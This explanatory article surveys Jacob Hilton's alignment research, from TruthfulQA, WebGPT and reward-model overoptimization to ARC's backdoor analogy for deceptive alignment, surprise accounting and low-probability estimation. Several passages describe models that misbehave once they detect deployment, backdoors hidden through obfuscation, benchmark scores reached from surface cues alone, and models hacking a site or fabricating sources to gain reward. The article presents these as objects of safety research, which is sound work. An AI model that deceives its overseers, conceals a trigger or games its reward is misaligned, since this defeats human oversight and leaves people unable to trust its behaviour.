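# Jacob Hilton on truthful language models, heuristic explanations and OpenAI's agreements

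## Hilton's career and his case for truthful language models

Jacob Hilton is a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He did a PhD in set theory at the University of Leeds and worked at the trading firm Jane Street before joining OpenAI. There he worked on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His papers from those years include *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), on a reinforcement learning algorithm, and *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), on what a game-playing network represents internally. He also co-wrote *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which a second network picks the solution most likely to be correct, and the InstructGPT paper (2022), in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions.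 He left OpenAI on terms that he later criticised in public, and moved to more theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he later led. In 2026 Paul Christiano returned as executive director and Hilton became VP of research, as Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026).

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. It continues a prompt the way such writing usually continues, which may not be what the user needs, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Much of Hilton's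 work at OpenAI concerned two problems with this training: a lot of what people write is false, and a reward model only approximates what people want.

### TruthfulQA and its critics

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced a benchmark to provoke what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a language model gives because people often write them. For example, GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Learning more from the training text makes this kind of error more likely, because people do write that. GPT-3 also once gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. That error was different, because the model had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a larger model should do better.

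The three wrote 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They started with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model to write 380 more, which they didn't test. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and a separate score recorded whether the answer was informative. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, and both truthful and informative on 21%. The human figures were 94% and 87%, based on a single participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

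Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. On the mirror question, the smallest GPT-3 gave the true but unhelpful answer that you smash a mirror, and only the largest repeated the superstition. Lin and colleagues explain this by saying that larger models are better at predicting their training text, including its misconceptions. But they had filtered the questions against the largest GPT-3, which might instead have selected for odd phrasing that large models handle badly. To check, they wrote questions with the same syntax that didn't test for misconceptions. Larger models did better on these, which favours the first explanation.

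The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA later turned out to have a flaw. Lin and colleagues had scored it by the probability a model assigned to each answer separately, but other researchers began showing models all the options at once. Alex Turner (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on that version with the question hidden. One of its rules eliminates any answer that implies another answer, since only one option can be correct. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine. The other rule picks the odd one out. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released a version with one true and one false answer per question. (Hilton was not among its authors.) They compared models on both versions and concluded that models had probably not been exploiting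 the flaw, partly because nearly all scored higher with two options than with five or six. This is weak evidence, since guessing scores 50% on the new version and about 20% on the old. The close correlation they found between the two sets of scores is better evidence.

The repair soon proved inadequate. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on half of the new pairs without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the rest. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% using only six surface cues, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation matters most, with 25% of the true answers opening with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. As Namjoo and colleagues concede, "no" is often the right reply to a question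 about a misconception. Even so, a score is hard to interpret as a measure of truthfulness if a classifier can come close to it without seeing the questions. According to Namjoo and colleagues' project page, 68.9% would beat 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard in September 2026, though those models had to answer the questions.

They removed the pairs that most reinforced the cues. That left 476 of 790, on which the six-cue classifier scores 52.2%. Fourteen models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (a rank correlation of 0.915), so the leak seems to distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models. TruthfulQA remains a default test of truthfulness in widely used evaluation software, but the finding that made it famous no longer holds. Evans and colleagues report that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that even models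 without further training improve with size.

### WebGPT

If imitating the web leads language models to produce falsehoods, one response is to train them on a different objective. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer open-ended questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

At each step the model receives a written summary of the current state, including the question and the text of the current page. This summary is its only memory of earlier steps. The model must reply with one command. It can search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the page, or quote a passage. The software stores each quotation with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit, it receives the question and its stored quotations and writes an answer from them.

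GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so the team trained it to imitate people, using about 6,000 examples of them browsing. The team then collected around 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The quotations were largely meant to help the judges, because checking whether a source supports a claim is far easier than researching the claim. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest.

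People preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The first figure is more meaningful because both answers in that comparison had references, and a system that only imitated its demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50%. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT was truthful 75% of the time and both truthful and informative 54% of the time, well above GPT-3. It could still make serious errors when it used a poor source, such as affirming that one can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

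Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure gives a model an incentive to pick references that judges will find convincing, whether or not they fairly represent the evidence. Reinforcement learning against the reward model added little when the system was choosing among 64 samples. One reason they suggested was that the reward model was easy to overoptimize.

### What happens when a model is pushed too hard on a learned reward

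*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured that effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the team used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving.

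Two formulas describe the curve, one for choosing the best of *n* samples and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Here *R* is the gold score, with the starting model at zero, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient α captures the gain from optimization and β the rate at which that gain erodes; the team fitted both to data. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually.

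For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing among 64 samples, as WebGPT did, moves a model only about 3.2 units. Gao and colleagues proposed their first formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its prediction by extending the experiment to *n* = 60,000, and the prediction held. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

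Bigger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Overoptimization can arise if, for example, longer answers are usually better in the reward model's training data. The reward model then rewards length, and optimization pushes the language model to write answers so long that the pattern no longer holds. Under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final score, which is an argument for keeping people involved throughout training.

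The gold model is a stand-in for human judges, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what judges mark and what they actually want. The models also weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might not hold for models that were. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences with no separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for it.

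### The warm-up proposal

In January 2022, a month after WebGPT, Hilton published the reasoning behind this work in a post, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Hilton defines a warm-up as a goal that is practical (a team could plausibly reach it within a few years), valuable (it leads naturally to projects that help align AGI), and similar in structure to aligned AGI.

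Much of Hilton's argument depends on the similarity between truthful language models and aligned AGI. Nobody can foresee which side projects a research programme will produce, so he wants a goal close enough to aligned AGI that unplanned work is likely to be useful for it too. A truthful language model has to compete with the best systems of its day, its rare failures matter, and simple human approval is not a good enough training signal, as WebGPT's references had begun to suggest. Hilton argues that all of this will also be true of aligned AGI, with higher stakes.

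Hilton wants language models to avoid negligent falsehoods, rather than all false statements. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the AI system could feasibly have known this. If a model gets an obscure date wrong because it never learned it, the model lacks a capability. But if it could have known better, its training has failed to direct a capability it has, and Hilton regards that as a clear case of misalignment. He also thinks negligent falsehoods are easier to identify than negligent harm or unhelpfulness, offer a natural place to draw the line in standards and policy, and connect directly with the long-term fear that AI will deceive people. Unlike plain falsehood, negligence requires a judgment about what a system could feasibly have known. Hilton accepts this and would settle for work on falsehoods that are plausibly negligent.

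He had in mind a text-only assistant, competitive with its contemporaries, that hedges when it might be wrong but does not hedge everything. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims would not be negligent falsehoods. 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system would be unable to get it to state a negligent falsehood within ten back-and-forth messages. He called these numbers indicative. He thought that combining WebGPT's methods with adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them) and some form of debate between models could produce such a system without fundamental new insights.

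Hedged claims are exempt, so the target depends on models hedging when they are uncertain. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research to which Hilton contributed, Evans asked for models whose stated confidence matches their knowledge. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) by training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The confidence levels stayed moderately accurate when the type of problem changed.

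### Objections and replies

One of three objections Hilton himself raised is that a programme organised around a product will drift from the core of alignment. He found this reasonable, and his answer was to keep some of the discipline of projects designed to test a particular method. He granted that such projects might well be the most valuable at the margin. He thought the strength of the objection depends on how far one trusts current accounts of the danger and how sophisticated the eventual solution will have to be. If simple methods might solve part of the problem, it is worth trying them seriously to find out what they leave unsolved.

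Another concerns letting AI act on the web. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but Nakano and colleagues had already noted that a system with access to web forms might edit Wikipedia to fabricate a source, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward it for doing so. Hilton replied that more capable AI needs less access to do harm, so a restriction would have to be severe to achieve much, and would greatly hinder research. He preferred to face the risks, with monitoring, while the stakes were low, and proposed that people think hard before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. By 2026 the stakes had risen. Christiano's example of current misbehaviour is a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward.

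Another objection, which applies to RLHF as a whole, is that the work resembles ordinary product development. A more truthful model is worth more money, so the work may draw investment into larger systems, and companies might have done it anyway. Hilton defended RLHF as alignment research on the grounds that something like it seems necessary for getting AI systems to follow objectives that people choose, and that the existing version needed improvement. He doubted that a team interested only in capabilities would have put so much into human feedback for WebGPT, and he expected few people outside the alignment community to take up negligent falsehoods in the near future. Later evidence counts against that last expectation if it is read broadly, since by 2025 Evans and colleagues attributed part of the rise in TruthfulQA scores to developers' own training for truthfulness. A commenter on Christiano's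 2026 post went further and argued that current models behave about as one would expect if developers had used reinforcement learning only to bring out economically useful skills.

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on Hilton's own post. Present-day models, on this view, do well on questions that resemble their training data, and a team could reach an impressive rate of honest answers without leaving that territory. The remaining few per cent would contain nearly the whole alignment problem, and people would feel pressure to write it off. Hilton agreed that this could happen and that the value of the work might depend on avoiding it. He pointed to adversarial training as the safeguard. The commenter was unpersuaded, because training on harder examples just widens the familiar territory. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

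 a fair reply: adversarial training can lower the failure rate on every kind of question its designers think to try, and says little about the kinds they cannot yet pose.

### The proposal against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Hilton was largely right on the narrow question of practicality. In January 2025 Evans and colleagues judged that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. They credited much of the improvement in truthfulness to the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage.

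It is harder to check his actual target, which concerns the share of unhedged claims in ordinary use that are negligently false. TruthfulQA does not measure that share, and benchmarks for hallucination (plausible but invented statements) also have flaws. Namjoo and colleagues ran their six cues on HaluEval QA, a widely used hallucination test, and separated true from false answers almost perfectly, scoring 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Invented answers averaged 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for accurate ones. On MedHallu, a medical test, the cues scored 0.821.

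Evans's call for research defines a truthful system as one that avoids false statements, and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. A system can therefore be truthful in every test without being honest. Christiano writes that current AI systems are fully aware when they are being evaluated, and he worries about a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If he is right, a researcher with ten messages may learn little beyond how a model behaves under examination. Inspecting the training data also has limits, because Hilton and seven co-authors found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one language model can pass traits to another through hidden signals in data. According to Evans's summary, this can happen even when the data consist only of simple numbers.

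Hilton also listed the conditions under which the work would be most useful. He assumed that transformative AI would resemble modern deep learning, as it does so far, and that it was 10 to 40 years away, which from January 2022 means 2032 to 2062. Christiano suspects that the changes still to come before broadly superhuman AI will be smaller than those of the last ten years. At the same pace, they would be finished before 2036, and he expects AI to speed up the work. The plausible dates are therefore now near the start of Hilton's range or earlier, which leaves less time to apply the lessons of a warm-up.

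The assumption of a slow takeoff has held up better. Hilton explained in the comments that the important point was continuity. If capabilities grow without a sudden jump, alignment work can keep pace and catch serious misalignment early. In 2022 he saw no clear signs of power-seeking or deliberate deception in language models. By 2026 Christiano was describing models that take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at their tasks, though he judged that existing systems will not take over. Visible misbehaviour in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe is roughly what gradual progress should produce, but the remedies may not keep working. One commenter in 2022 compared them to the methods that make small children believe in Santa, which fail once the children grow up, and Christiano fears that penalising bad behaviour may teach models to avoid the penalty.

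Hilton also assumed that alignment would not need vastly more theoretical insight, though it might need some. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC's research, which Hilton now helps direct, aims to have a theory ready in case they do.

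## Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A model that behaves well on the inputs tested may still behave badly on others, and RLHF has a similar limit. In a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said that RLHF is good at improving average behaviour on inputs like those in training, but poor at guaranteeing anything about the worst case or unfamiliar inputs.

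He had in mind a failure called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but is disposed to behave badly in other circumstances. Such a model would infer its training objective and perform well on it until it detected signs that training was over. On ordinary training inputs, it would look just like a reliably cooperative model.

### Backdoors as a stand-in

Deceptive alignment depends on a model's internal reasoning, which is hard to define mathematically, so Hilton and his colleagues at ARC studied backdoors as a simpler analogy. A backdoor is a modification that changes a model's behavior on inputs that contain a secret trigger, such as a password, but leaves it the same on almost all others. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the unmodified model to a trustworthy AI system, the backdoored model to a deceptive one, and the trigger to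 a situation in which the deceptive system stops cooperating. Nobody plants deceptive alignment on purpose, so the analogy treats the training process as an adversary.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turned this into a game about functions that output 0 or 1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender is equally likely to receive *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on further random inputs.

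The random trigger makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that nearly always agree and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could then pass for the original, and the defender could only guess.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/*d*. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs to which the available functions can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains a new function on a few of the suspect function's outputs, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. The samples must be few so that most runs miss the points where *f* and *f*\* differ. With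 about 1/(5ε) samples, a run has at most one chance in five of hitting such a point, and voting makes that risk negligible. The remaining risk is the error from learning from so few samples, which grows in proportion to *d*ε.

The result reverses when the defender must run in polynomial time (no faster growth than a fixed power of the problem's size). Under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a circuit so well that the defender does barely better than chance. The attacker starts with a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key, changes its output at the trigger, and passes the result through an obfuscator, which disguises how a circuit works without changing its behaviour. A defender with the key could find the trigger easily. Hilton concluded in his talk that defenders should examine the training data and the model during training to see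 when a backdoor is introduced.

Neither result applies directly to deceptive alignment. ARC points out that the voting strategy exploits the randomness of the trigger, whereas a deceptive model would reason carefully about when to misbehave. A newly trained model might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The cryptographic construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, but trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand, so a looser kind of obfuscation is a realistic concern.

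A smaller result about decision trees suggested a different defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defender measures how deep a given input's leaf is, without running the tree on any other input. A leaf 20 steps down receives about one in a million uniformly random inputs. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs must involve a deep leaf, and a tree of modest size rarely sends a random input to one, so a deep leaf is grounds for suspicion. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it depends on how the function computed its answer.

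They had few other examples. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers, even though every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. This defeats a defense that looks for gates receiving unusual combinations, so a defender would have to understand how the gates work together.

### Why proof is too strict

In June 2024, Hilton set out ARC's approach to this kind of understanding in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has some property. In work that ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound, while the shortest established only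 that the accuracy was at least 0%. Among the proofs in between, those that used more of the network's structure gave tighter bounds for their length.

Hilton took this as a clear demonstration that shorter proofs offer better explanations. But he doesn't expect the method to scale to large networks, because a proof must account for every possible interaction between the parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a worst-case error term, which loosens the guarantee. In his example, an image network has a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later neuron that also detects curves. The weights between them seem to explain the later neuron's behaviour, but a proof based on those weights would also have to show that no "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers reasonably assume that there isn't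 one unless somebody finds it.

It is also hard to prove that something lacks structure. About a tenth of the digits of π appear to be zeros. Mathematicians expect this to continue because they know of no reason for one digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved that it will.

A heuristic explanation is a formal best guess about a computation, assuming no structure beyond what has been pointed out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate that one in ten is a zero. If someone later found a pattern in the digits, the estimate would change, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover. Confidence in a heuristic explanation therefore has to come from a thorough search for structure. The idea goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which proposed estimating the average of two quantities'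 product as the product of their averages when there is no specific information about how they are related.

ARC tried this on the network that Gross and colleagues had studied. A draft by Gabriel Wu approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds were. The comparison slightly favors the estimates, because they can err in either direction, while a proven bound has to hold in every case.

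### Surprise accounting

Heuristic explanations need a measure of quality, since one could "explain" any behaviour by listing what the network does on each input. Hilton's proposal, surprise accounting, scores an explanation by adding two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding two quantities. The first measures how much had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, where an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, and a lower total is better.

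Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
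| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE, so each adds one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which makes a long run of TRUE much less surprising. Noticing the gate adds one bit, because it could have been an AND.

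The NOT gates also follow a pattern across the two halves of the circuit. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15. In the 8 pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other 7, either both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, on top of the earlier one. The two halves therefore start out perfectly anticorrelated, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the anticorrelation is halved at each of the next three layers, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance that the final gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which at this stage saves barely enough bits to offset those 15.

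Finally, every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. There are 7 such pairs, so noting this takes 7 bits. The bottom half is now exactly the negation of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true, so no surprise remains. Here the explanation amounts to a proof, but explanations needn't be proofs in general. For example, the output of a good cryptographic hash function may have no better explanation than that it behaves as if it were random.

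In Hilton's account, an explanation is complete when its total surprise matches the amount of optimization used to produce the behaviour. He had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR gate. Matching the bottom half to the top determined 7 gates and 14 wires, and the joint determined one more gate and one more matching pair of wires. That makes 23 two-way choices, the same as the final score, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation unless some pattern arose by accident. By the same test, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has only memorised its answers.

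Readers of the post asked why the OR gate should add one bit of surprise. Hilton replied that he had assumed a reference class, a set of circuits from which this one might have come, in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. With a third equally likely kind of gate, the figure would be about 1.58 bits. He conceded that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to formalizing the method, and that ARC had not resolved the problem. He hoped to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use classes without a precise distribution. In the circuit, the 23-bit explanation would have the lowest total surprise under any sensible choice, but counting slightly more bits per wire would reverse the order of the two middle explanations. In a real network, where the possible structures are much more varied, such small differences could determine which explanation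 a search selects.

Another reader noticed that surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle that favors the model giving the shortest description of some data. Hilton agreed that the basic idea was the same but said the tasks differ. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select a simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting instead has to explain why the existing circuit behaves as it does. This is the right task for safety work, since a simple model that matches a network on every tested input could leave out the part of the network that causes trouble.

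It is less clear how to use the method on a claim that nobody knows to be true, such as that a model will never do a certain bad thing. Hilton suggested starting from a claim that sampling can support, for example that the bad behaviour occurs less than once in a million inputs, then finding the best explanation of that claim and seeing how likely the behaviour is under it. In the circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of the weaker claim that the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time, and it shows that the output is always TRUE. He also suggested explaining the model's overall performance first and then adjusting the explanation to focus on rare events, which leads to low probability estimation. Both suggestions work only if a good explanation of ordinary behaviour also covers the mechanism behind the rare failure. This is most doubtful for a deceptive model,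 and the difficulty came up again in the debate over David Matolcsi's later criticisms of ARC's agenda.

### Estimates that cannot predict their own errors

ARC also asked what properties any good method of heuristic estimation should have. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) imagine an algorithm 𝔾 that takes a mathematical expression *Y* and a set of arguments Π and estimates *Y* based on those arguments. They propose that 𝔾 should not be able to predict its own errors.

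Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the total is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. Once the algorithm has all twenty computations, it should return the true answer, 78. At no point should it be able to foresee which way the next argument will push it, because it ought to have moved already. For any smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π, this gives the condition

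𝔾(*Y* | Π′) = 𝔾(𝔾(*Y* | Π) | Π′)

The best current guess of a later, better-informed estimate is the current estimate itself. The law of iterated expectations in probability theory has the same form.

The condition was hard to use. An algorithm might satisfy it by recognising expressions of this form and treating them as a special case. The condition also does not directly constrain estimates for simple inputs, because even the simplest instance contains the algorithm's own code. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the errors to average zero over a specified distribution of problems. They tested this on the permanent of a matrix, a quantity like the determinant but without the minus signs. The obvious way to combine three reasonable estimates of the permanent satisfies the requirement, but sometimes gives a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent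 cannot be negative. A more natural combination, which multiplies two of the estimates and divides by the third, never gives a negative answer for such matrices but fails the requirement. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, much like the choice of reference class in surprise accounting. They rejected this version and had no satisfactory replacement.

### From explanations to anomaly detection

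In October 2024 ARC published Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which places heuristic explanations at the base of a diagram of the whole programme. The two goals near the top are to keep AI systems aligned on unfamiliar inputs and to get them to report what they actually believe, instead of what they predict a person would think. Heuristic explanations are meant to serve these goals through low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons.

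Suppose a network does well on its training data. One first finds a set of arguments that explains why, so that an estimate based on them alone correctly predicts good performance. The network then appears to do well on a new input. If an estimate based on the same arguments predicts this success, the network is probably working in the usual way. If the estimate predicts a poor result, the network has succeeded for some other reason, and the input deserves a closer look. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that normally scores well because it makes good decisions, but on one occasion scores well because it has laundered money in a way the scoring system did not detect.

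This would be a mechanistic defence in the sense of the backdoor paper. It doesn't require a person to understand the explanation, and it could in principle catch a model that had tampered with the evidence its overseers rely on. ARC hoped to find explanations automatically by starting with a generic one that has adjustable parameters, then tuning these to minimise total surprise while the network is being trained.

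The post calls surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". The plan also requires every possible behaviour of a network to have an explanation, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, but some facts may not have one. For example, a chess network might store the value of a queen relative to a pawn as a number derived only from the results of many games.

### The critique beneath the post

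A commenter on the post liked ARC's work on independence assumptions but saw no results that justified putting it at the root of such an ambitious diagram, and compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata. The commenter thought surprise accounting was useful for measuring an interpretation someone already has, but didn't show how to find one. For example, the commenter said ARC had not proposed independence assumptions that would describe how an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur. The commenter wanted ARC to work more closely with researchers who study particular networks and describe their findings in ordinary language.

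Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and admitted that his reply didn't fully rebut it. He defended some of the agenda's commitments more firmly than others. He was comfortable defending the search for mathematical rather than verbal explanations, and thought it promising to require that they fit the intuitions behind surprise accounting. He considered basing them on independence assumptions a reasonable best guess, but didn't think ARC should be committed to it. He thought the detailed properties in the iterated-expectations paper were probably too specific, and that ARC had spent too much effort on them.

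He argued for a mathematical approach because advanced AI systems will have concepts for which people have no words, so explanations in ordinary language must eventually fail. He also noted that gradient descent, a simple automatic procedure, produces all the complexity of a trained network, and thought that a similar procedure might find the explanations. He added that interpretability research had so far done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. The commenter answered that practical use is a poor test of a young science, since Darwin's theory counted as progress before anyone used it to breed better crops. The commenter also said that successful mathematical theories in physics had developed through close contact with real systems.

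Hilton's last argument does more to show that the field is open than to support ARC's approach, and he seemed to recognise this when he called all such approaches, including his own, unproven. In 2024, ARC's evidence was mainly a draft about one small network and a circuit in which Hilton had planted the structure himself. In his reply, he committed ARC to looking for concrete cases that would either convince others of its intuitions or lead it to give them up. The agenda did change, and in 2026 ARC reported that much of what it now considered central did not appear in the bird's eye view.

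## Estimating rare failures without random sampling

ARC's newer agenda centres on low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) formally states the problem as estimating how often a catastrophe occurs, given a distribution of inputs, a model and a precise test for catastrophe. A developer who can run the model a billion times will probably see no catastrophe if the rate is well below one in a billion. Rates that low still matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change.

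Hilton's example is a deceptively aligned model that checks whether the year is 2032 and misbehaves if it is. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies. Hilton would randomise the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name, hoping that a tiny fraction of the fakes would be convincing. An estimator that examined the model's internals might then find that three neurons firing together would cause the bad behaviour. It could include that possibility in its estimate even if nobody had found an input that makes all three fire.

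ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) quantifies the advantage. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each holds on one input in a million, and they are independent. The chance of all three is then 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

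### Experiments on small language models

Gabriel Wu and Hilton had already tested several methods on transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. Each input was a string of tokens (words or parts of words) drawn independently of one another. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose these tokens at random from those for which this happened on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and Wu and Hilton used a billion runs to establish the true rates.

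One family of methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the target event is more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. The simpler version used gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely, then sampled those tokens more often. The other moved from input to input by substituting tokens, favouring inputs that made the event more likely.

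The other family of methods, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal activations. The best version splits each final-layer activation into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns *n* runs into *n*² synthetic examples, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

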